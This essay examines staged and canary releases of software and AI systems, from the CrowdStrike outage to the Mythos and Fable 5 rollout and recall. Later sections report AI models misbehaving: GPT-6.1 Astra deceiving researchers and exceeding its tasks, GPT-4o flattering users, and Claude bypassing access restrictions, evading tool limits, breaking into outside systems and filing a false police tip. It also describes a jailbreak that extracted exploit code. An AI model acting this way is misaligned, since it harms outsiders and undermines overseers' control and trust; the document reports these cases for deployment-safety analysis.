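On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. It affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

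CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company did not stage its frequent updates to the data the software used to recognise threats.

The software contained a fault that had gone unnoticed since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a threat-detection feature that expected 21 pieces of information but received only 20. The company's tests and its first four updates for the feature accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the software never had to read it. One of the July updates required a specific value, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing piece.

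A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because crashes are easy to see and began soon after computers received the update. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If it had sent the update to only 1% of the affected computers during that time, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But canaries for the first four updates would have missed the fault, because those updates never used the 21st piece of information. The company with 100 sites could make a similar mistake if it treated months of safe payments as evidence that the agent could safely negotiate contracts.

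Withdrawing the update also didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reports that it took until July 29 for about 99% of its Windows installations to be back online. The company has since introduced canaries and staged releases for these updates, with a waiting period after each stage.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar outage on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were gradually changing a database that produced a file for the company's bot-detection system. Every five minutes, the database generated a new copy of the file, which went to the whole network. If the copy came from a part of the database that engineers had already changed, it was too large for the software to handle, and machines worldwide began to fail.

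Service could recover five minutes later with a good file, then fail again with the next bad one. Engineers initially suspected an attack because of this pattern. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

The database change was gradual, but its effects were not contained because every copy of the file went everywhere. An agent with full permission at only five offices could cause a similar containment failure by making a mistake in a price list that all 100 offices use.

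Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the same gap CrowdStrike had found. Cloudflare released software in stages, but it changed settings and data files everywhere within seconds. On December 5, another such change broke 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes.

Both companies moved quickly because they were trying to recognise or block new attacks, and each hour spent on a canary would have left most customers without the latest protection. But these incidents suggest that even urgent updates need a short canary, since a few minutes on a small share of machines would probably have revealed the crashes.

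By 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged releases and automatic rollback to these changes. Its software now keeps using the last working file if it can't read a new one, and the company expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic. Some updates go first to customers who don't pay, which limits the commercial damage from a fault but raises the same fairness problem as choosing free sites whose customers have small accounts.

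### Knight Capital's partial release

A partial release can also create a fault. The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after technicians failed to install new code on one of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

On July 27, technicians had started installing the new code on a few servers at a time. The server they missed still contained old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, the firm had moved the function this old code used to check whether an order was complete, without retesting the old code. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on.

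When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the affected orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending trades for orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The firm had installed the code in stages, but these stages weren't a useful canary because the stock exchange programme that needed the code didn't start until August 1. Until then, the code had handled no customer orders. Nobody had tested the combination of old and new servers either. Every canary release runs two versions side by side, so engineers need to check that the versions work together as well as separately.

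The firm also had warnings and limits that didn't stop the trades. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the server from trading once the account exceeded it. The firm ended up with more than $6 billion in unwanted positions.

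Losses from one server in eight were enough to leave the whole firm short of capital. A small canary release, like a small drug trial, doesn't limit the harm from each exposure. The company's prepaid accounts would cap spending only if payments stopped automatically when the money ran out.

### What a canary cannot show

A canary can't reveal harm that takes longer to appear than the canary lasts. An agent that approves slightly too many risky loans could look successful for months, until customers begin to miss payments.

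Harm can also build up over many releases. Suppose engineers ignore any slowdown below 2%, and each new version is 1% slower than the last. Every version passes, but after 20 releases the service is 22% slower. Engineers would see the total slowdown only by comparing versions with a fixed target.

Some harms appear only at scale. Google notes that performance faults typically show up only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet time of day is likely to miss them. AI agents could cause similar problems by all making the same decision at once. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 units in stock, and each office's agent responds to a rumour of a shortage by ordering 50. Five free sites would order 250 units and cause no trouble, but a hundred would order 5,000 and create the shortage they were trying to avoid. No statistical test could find this effect in the results from the five sites, because their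 orders are too small to cause it.

The 3/n rule also fails against attackers, because they choose when to cause a failure. Suppose a criminal discovers how to empty the agent's prepaid account at each site, which holds $20,000. Attacking during the trial would yield at most $100,000 and would probably lead the company to fix the flaw. If the company later gives the agent the same freedom and account balance at all 100 sites, the attack could yield $2 million. The criminal does better on average by waiting if the chance that the company will expand without finding the flaw is more than 5%.

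The company can pay people to attack the agent during the trial, or use software to search for weaknesses. This would find some flaws that ordinary use would not. But Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches can miss a harmful behaviour if they look for the wrong kind of attack, and can also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

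## How AI systems are released in stages

AI developers began releasing models in stages largely because people can misuse them, and not only to catch faults such as crashes, which a canary release can reveal. A model that works exactly as designed can still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Developers have therefore limited who gets a new model and what they can use it for, as well as how many people get it.

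### GPT-2 and iterative deployment

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent prose. OpenAI at first published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because it feared that people would use the full version to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was, how well software could detect it and whether anyone was misusing the model.

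OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was weak reassurance, because a fake review written by GPT-2 looks much like any other fake review. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on a detector alone. Delaying the full model's release had also lost some of its purpose by then, because two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own model of the same size in August.

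OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, making the same, more capable version available to everyone each time. It could stop after any stage but couldn't take back a version it had released, because people would still have the files they had downloaded.

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved customers send it requests. This let the company see how people used the model and cut off their access. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in late 2021 and came to call its approach iterative deployment, releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each before the next. It argued in 2023 that many small steps are safer than one large step that has to go right the first time.

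OpenAI got some evidence for this from GPT-3. It reported in 2022 that it had worried about disinformation campaigns but had also found kinds of misuse it had not expected to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Testers might never have thought to look for these, but the misuse was frequent and visible in the company's records, so even a modest trial would probably have revealed it. Wide release is a worse way to discover rare failures, especially if the first one could be catastrophic.

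### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview much more narrowly because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these skills as the main reason for not selling the model to everyone. The company offered it to organisations that maintain important software and restricted its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic limited the release voluntarily, as its safety policy did not require it to.

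Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the programme's launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and committed up to $100 million in free usage.

The table shows how access changed. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 replaced the preview in June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

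| Date in 2026 | Access with fewer safeguards | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | None |
| April 7 | About 50 organisations, for cybersecurity only | None |
| June 2 | Anthropic starts adding about 150 organisations | None |
| June 9 | Existing partners can switch to Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 |
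| June 26 | The US government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | None |
| July 1 | Talks continue on access for other partners | Fable 5 returns |

In April, access resembled a barbell, because a few organisations could use a very powerful model and everyone else had nothing comparable. The growth from 50 partners to 200 was a gradual expansion. But Anthropic chose its partners very differently from a company looking for five safe trial sites. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

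Giving early access to the organisations with the most to lose makes sense if the main danger is that criminals will soon have a similar model, since those organisations gain the most from a head start. It makes less sense as protection against unknown faults in the model. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but warned that its rare misbehaviour could be very concerning because it was so capable. To guard against such faults, a barbell strategy would start with software whose failures would be easy to repair. Restricting partners to cybersecurity limits what they use the model for, but it doesn't limit the damage a mistake in that work could do.

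Anthropic said it would release a model this capable to the public once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On June 2, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet. A week later, it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough for general release. These safeguards were presumably almost ready on June 2, but outsiders had no published threshold for judging whether the company had met its condition. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months.

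The June release was closer to risk tiers than to a barbell. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes programs called classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, the public gets essentially the same performance as Glasswing partners, who can use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give a few biologists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

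Permission depends on both the user and the topic, which is more precise than giving each user a single level. But tiers protect people only from dangers already identified. A hidden fault in the model's ordinary bookkeeping, for example, would have reached the public on the first day.

Even for a known danger, tests before release are small compared with public use. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards for rewards. They found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour), although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Suppose a model has 200 million users and one in a million spends an hour a day trying to break it. Those 200 people would match the researchers' 1,000 hours in five days. Anthropic expected someone to succeed eventually, so it also keeps records of all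 use of these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

The division into two versions continued after the first release. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the versions available in September were Fable 5.1, for everyone, and Mythos 5.1, for vetted organisations.

### The June order and the recall

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence.

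Under the order, a model goes first to the government, then to trusted partners, and then to everyone else. The order limits the first stage to 30 days but sets no limit on the second, and it doesn't specify what evidence should be required before a model enters the third.

Ten days later, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived three days after the launch and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

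Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found they could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

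The episode shows that a developer can stop a model within hours if it runs on servers the developer controls, though suspending Fable 5 couldn't erase anything an attacker had already learned from it. The suspension also cut off a huge number of harmless users, because Anthropic had no way to suspend only foreign users. The company with 100 sites should be able to lock one without shutting down the rest, or it will hesitate to stop a trial that needs stopping.

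Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On June 26, the Commerce Department cleared it for "certain trusted partners", and Fortune (2026) reported no matching change for Fable 5. For five days, a few American organisations had access to Mythos 5, while the public had access to neither model. This was closer to a barbell than the release Anthropic had planned, though it resulted from negotiations rather than design.

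Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release any new model. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument. Still, a rule for stopping a trial needs to specify how serious a failure must be, and nobody had agreed on a threshold. Anthropic and other companies have since begun drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

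Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks of the June order. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press accepts that some technical details should stay secret, but suggests a public measure of computing power or capability so developers know whether the review applies to them.

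According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also does not cover open models, which anyone can download, once developers have released them. This may be realistic, since nobody can recall downloaded files. But any check on an open model then has to happen before release, and Chinese developers have little reason to seek the US government's approval.

### The preview of GPT-5.6

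OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 to what it called a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked for this limit. The limit applied to all three models, from the most capable, Sol, to the cheapest, Luna. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part, but *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the partners as government-approved organisations. It adds that they could also get versions with relaxed safeguards.

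This was the first stage of a gradual release. OpenAI planned to make the models widely available within weeks, after more testing and coordination with officials, but it didn't publish which results would trigger or prevent the wider release. Economists who study speed limits on new technology assume that the regulator sets the pace by a rule based on its own evidence. In this case, outsiders knew that access was limited but couldn't tell what rule would determine when it expanded.

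OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy, because the model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. But the company acknowledged that tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one of its own reasons for releasing Sol in phases.

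The preview was partly meant to test whether the safeguards stopped misuse without blocking legitimate work. Trusted partners are well suited to testing whether legitimate work is blocked, but they can show much less about whether misuse is stopped, because officials and OpenAI picked organisations that were unlikely to attack anyone. For evidence about attacks, the company relied on outside testers and on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on powerful chips.

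Twenty partners are also too few to reveal problems that only unusual customers have. If a fault affects one organisation in 20, the chance that at least one of the 20 partners encounters it is 64%. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 2%. Even with 200 partners, the number in the expanded Glasswing programme, the chance would be 18%.

### Who should have access first

OpenAI said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. In June, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need advanced cybersecurity tools. The 200 organisations in Glasswing are at most 0.1% of that number. Also in June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similarly capable models within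 six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

A small group of defenders can still protect many people. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, and when a company fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. However, a hospital that relies on its own specialised software gains little from repairs to other software. Anthropic also found that checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Giving the model to more organisations would therefore not improve security in proportion to the number of new users, unless they also had people to make the repairs.

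Limited access also favours the organisations that get it. Several of Glasswing's launch partners are among the world's largest technology companies. Their commercial advantage was smaller because they could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, not for ordinary product development. Access to a general-purpose model like GPT-5.6 without such a restriction would be worth more to a business and harder for its excluded competitors to accept. Foreign organisations also risk losing access for longer. Anthropic's new partners in June came from more than 15 countries, but American organisations regained Mythos 5 first after the recall.

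The argument for wide release is strongest if attackers will soon have the same abilities, because a delay then shortens the head start defenders get. It is weaker for a model that may act dangerously on its own, because releasing it sooner wouldn't help anyone defend against it and each new user would increase exposure to the danger.

### Models kept inside the company

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and go beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026),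 in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

OpenAI withheld the model from the public entirely after an internal trial, in which staff had to let the model act to discover how it behaved. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a nearly finished product because of internal tests, but it doesn't show how many faults such tests miss.

Keeping a model inside the company can be a risky kind of barbell, even though only a few experts use it. A developer's own systems contain its models, its training code and often its customers' data. A model that writes software for its developer can also introduce a fault into products that millions of people use. In terms of the earlier calculations, internal use has few free sites, but the chance that a failure spreads beyond them could be high.

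Anthropic recognised some of this risk with Mythos Preview. For the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, mainly to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. A review that short would reveal only faults that appear quickly. By comparison, the volunteers in the Rennes drug trial became ill on the fifth day. Anthropic also acknowledged that it found problems in its safety processes only after staff had begun using the model.

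By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could ever safely release their strongest models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills drew on more than two dozen sources. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group of outsiders, or stop training more powerful models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*).

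The second option is the closest to a barbell, but it depends on containment. Some of the sources said the most advanced models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. If so, the first option isn't safe either. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The sources were anonymous, and the reports give too little detail about the tests to judge how serious the failures were. But people who work with these models have more relevant evidence than outsiders do, and many of them would lose money if their employer stopped selling its best products.

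A developer that rules out internal use can still test a model in isolation from real systems, but it would learn less about how the model behaves in ordinary work. This tradeoff is easy to justify if the model's escape could cause irreversible harm, but harder if its worst likely mistake is deleting a file that has a backup.

### What experts think of staged deployment

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, mass-casualty weapons, and discrimination. They could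 also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible and explain their answers.

One of the 27 measures was to deploy powerful models in stages. Under the survey's definition, a developer starts with few applications and users, then expands as close monitoring raises its confidence in the model. It must also complete this process on its own servers before letting anyone download the model. This is a ramp, so the answers don't show whether a ramp is better than a barbell. Other measures on the list resemble parts of a barbell or a tiered system, such as checking customers' identities before giving them a high-risk model and restricting a model's ability to act on its own.

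At least 91% of the experts considered each measure, including staged deployment, technically feasible. But staged deployment isn't among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities. They chose those eight based on the strength of agreement and on how often experts included each measure in their preferred combination of ten.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, by type of risk |
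|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside review of a developer's testing methods | 63–83% |
| Thresholds, set by a third party, that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |

A staged release depends on several of these priorities, so they are a weaker argument against staged deployment than they may seem. Expanding slowly reduces risk only if users report incidents and someone has the authority to stop the release. Assessments before deployment also have gaps that a staged release could help fill. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for models whose abilities change with the instructions and tools people give them.

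The survey measured expert opinion rather than results. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. None of these conditions held very well in the events of June 2026. Only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what developers would find practical. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and call for evidence on how well the measures work in practice.

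### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. It can provide a written plan for the trial and an authority with clear legal power to stop it, both of which the American previews lacked.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, where a company can test its system for a limited time before selling it, under a plan agreed with the authority. The original deadline for having a sandbox running was August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it by a year. The authority can suspend a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage to other people. This liability gives the company a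 reason to be careful, but it doesn't limit the damage the way a prepaid account limits spending.

The Act also allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, usually for up to six months with one possible six-month extension. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That last condition closely resembles the barbell strategy's requirement that a deployment be reversible. It would permit a trial of software that ranks job applications if the employer could reconsider everyone the software had rejected, but it would rule out an agent that sends irreversible payments.

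American proposals put more emphasis on removing rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they would reduce them. Ten years is far longer than most trials need, and by then the exemption would work more like a permanent change in the law. Utah and Texas have created smaller state programmes, and the Texas one limits most tests to 36 months.

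The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016 to let companies test new financial products on a limited number of real customers. The economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues compared companies that had entered the sandbox with similar ones that entered later or never did. Entering it increased the money a company raised by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%. Companies that took part were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

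These results suggest that investors value a regulator's supervision, perhaps because they learn something about the company from it or because it lowers the cost of following the rules. The results don't measure whether customers were safer. A sandbox could attract investment by finding faults early or by making a risky product look officially approved. To tell which, researchers would need to compare complaints and losses among customers of companies inside and outside the sandbox. AI regulators could collect these figures from the start, while there are still few companies.

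## What small AI trials have missed and what could be undone

The barbell strategy requires that a trial be bounded and that its operator be able to reverse it. Several AI deployments have gone wrong in ways that test these two conditions. Reversing an AI system can mean several things, some of which repair much more than others.

| What the operator does | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
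|---|---|---|
| Gives the model new instructions | Behaviour in later sessions, often within hours | Whatever the training got wrong |
| Returns to an earlier version | All later behaviour | Anything people did because of the faulty version |
| Withdraws one permission | The risky use | The same fault in other uses |
| Repairs outside effects | Records, payments and messages that someone can trace | Effects nobody has noticed, and decisions others have already made |
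| Deletes published model files | New downloads from that source | Every existing copy |

To repair outside effects, the operator also has to know what the system did.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please people sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks didn't stop the update.

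OpenAI ran the model on stored sets of questions, tested it for dangerous answers and had experienced staff chat with it. It then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users, as in a canary release. The model did well on the stored questions, and the users liked it. Some of the staff thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched the update.

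A bigger trial might not have helped. This fault was common enough that even a small group of users would have encountered it. But OpenAI was relying partly on how often people clicked thumbs-up, and people often approve of flattery. The fault probably raised the score that was supposed to reveal it. If so, more users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. The company with 100 sites could make the same mistake by judging its agent by branch managers' satisfaction, because an agent that approved every request would score very well.

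OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, they started returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and about five to fully reverse the release.

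Those few days were long enough to affect many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose 200 million of them used the faulty version, and it persuaded one in 100,000 to do something they later regretted. That would be 2,000 people, compared with 20 if OpenAI had held the release at 1% of users over the same weekend. Restoring the old version would not undo what those people had done, such as quitting a job or ending a friendship.

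OpenAI now intends to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user ratings look good. It also planned an early testing phase in which volunteers comment directly on a new model. Volunteers can describe a fault that no existing measure covers, though they may be unusually enthusiastic about the product.

### Claude on real websites

The sycophantic update was public, so millions of people could notice the fault. But nobody was watching closely when Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved during tests and internal work.

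Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups the incidents into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites.

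On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, Claude filled in a tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page and asking the police to get in touch. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

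Like the prepaid account, this limit covered only the harms its designers had anticipated. A rule that let Claude read pages but not send anything would have prohibited the tip, even if nobody had foreseen it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

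Anthropic concluded that all the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it disclosed in July and September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they also reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. These views are compatible. The tip did little harm because a police spam filter caught it, and officials have not explained why it did. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent ten weeks on a false lead before Anthropic knew there was anything to correct.

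Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This keeps the tests from harming outsiders through the web, but Anthropic can no longer use them to see how Claude treats real websites.

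Records lead to quick detection only if someone examines them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. That case dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

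One outside partner built the tests behind all four cases and mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. In the 100-site example, a barbell has a lower chance of total loss than uniform caution only if the containment failure rate is below 5%. These four cases can't be used to estimate that rate, but they show that a single configuration error can defeat containment several times.

The company with 100 sites could easily take longer than Anthropic to notice a problem. Suppose the agent at its five free sites handles 500 tasks a day and sends one false message in every 10,000 tasks, or one every 20 days. If staff review a random 1% of tasks, they would take an average of 2,000 days to come across one. A program that checked every task and recognised half the false messages would take about 40 days.

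### Waymo's cities and freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has expanded one city at a time and has been slower to allow its cars onto freeways. By November 2026, they could use freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 areas in total.)

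On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the decision to cars driving through construction zones. Potter reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety". A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The order applied only to California, but within a week the company had stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year.

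Staging clearly helped by letting Waymo withdraw a single permission and keep its cars running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that tests with trained specialists on board will continue, so the restriction also left room to learn under supervision.

Expanding city by city does less to contain a fault in the driving software. If every car runs much the same software, cars that handle traffic cones badly in San Francisco probably handle them badly in Phoenix too. That may be why Waymo paused everywhere. The second halt suggests that Waymo's reasons for reopening the freeways after the first were not sufficient, although the available accounts don't establish whether the same fault caused both.

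Waymo's overall safety record is good. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). This is much stronger evidence than an absence of complaints, because it compares a common kind of harm with a realistic alternative, human drivers.

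Deaths are rarer, so the same mileage is less informative about them. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have around a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. Even a record of no deaths would therefore be only moderately strong evidence that the cars were less deadly than human drivers.

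The injury figure also combines different kinds of roads. Freeways could be a small part of the total, so a serious problem there might barely change the average. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the figure wouldn't include them, even though a car that enters a closed lane could hit workers.

The figures don't show how much of this safety came from expanding slowly. Nobody has run a similar fleet that entered every city at once, and Waymo's cars might have done nearly as well with a faster expansion. The record also consists mostly of separate journeys, so it is little help in predicting an event that affects thousands of cars at the same time, such as a network failure that leaves them blocking the roads.

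By November 30, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recalled car can stay on the road. Until a repair exists, the operator has to restrict where or how the car drives, which again requires being able to withdraw one permission at a time.

### Published model weights

Anyone with suitable computers and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's help. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it can't make them switch or see what they use the model for.

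For the developer, publishing weights therefore fails both of the barbell's conditions. The number of users has no limit, each user chooses the permission level, and deleting the original files doesn't affect the copies. A developer can run a small trial first, but publication then takes the model from that trial to unlimited use in a single step.

Published weights can make one company's deployment of a model easier to reverse, even though nobody can reverse the publication. The company can cap the agent's spending, cut its connections and lock its sites, as it could with any other model. It can also keep a version that works well for as long as it likes, whereas a supplier that runs a closed model on its own servers may change or retire it.

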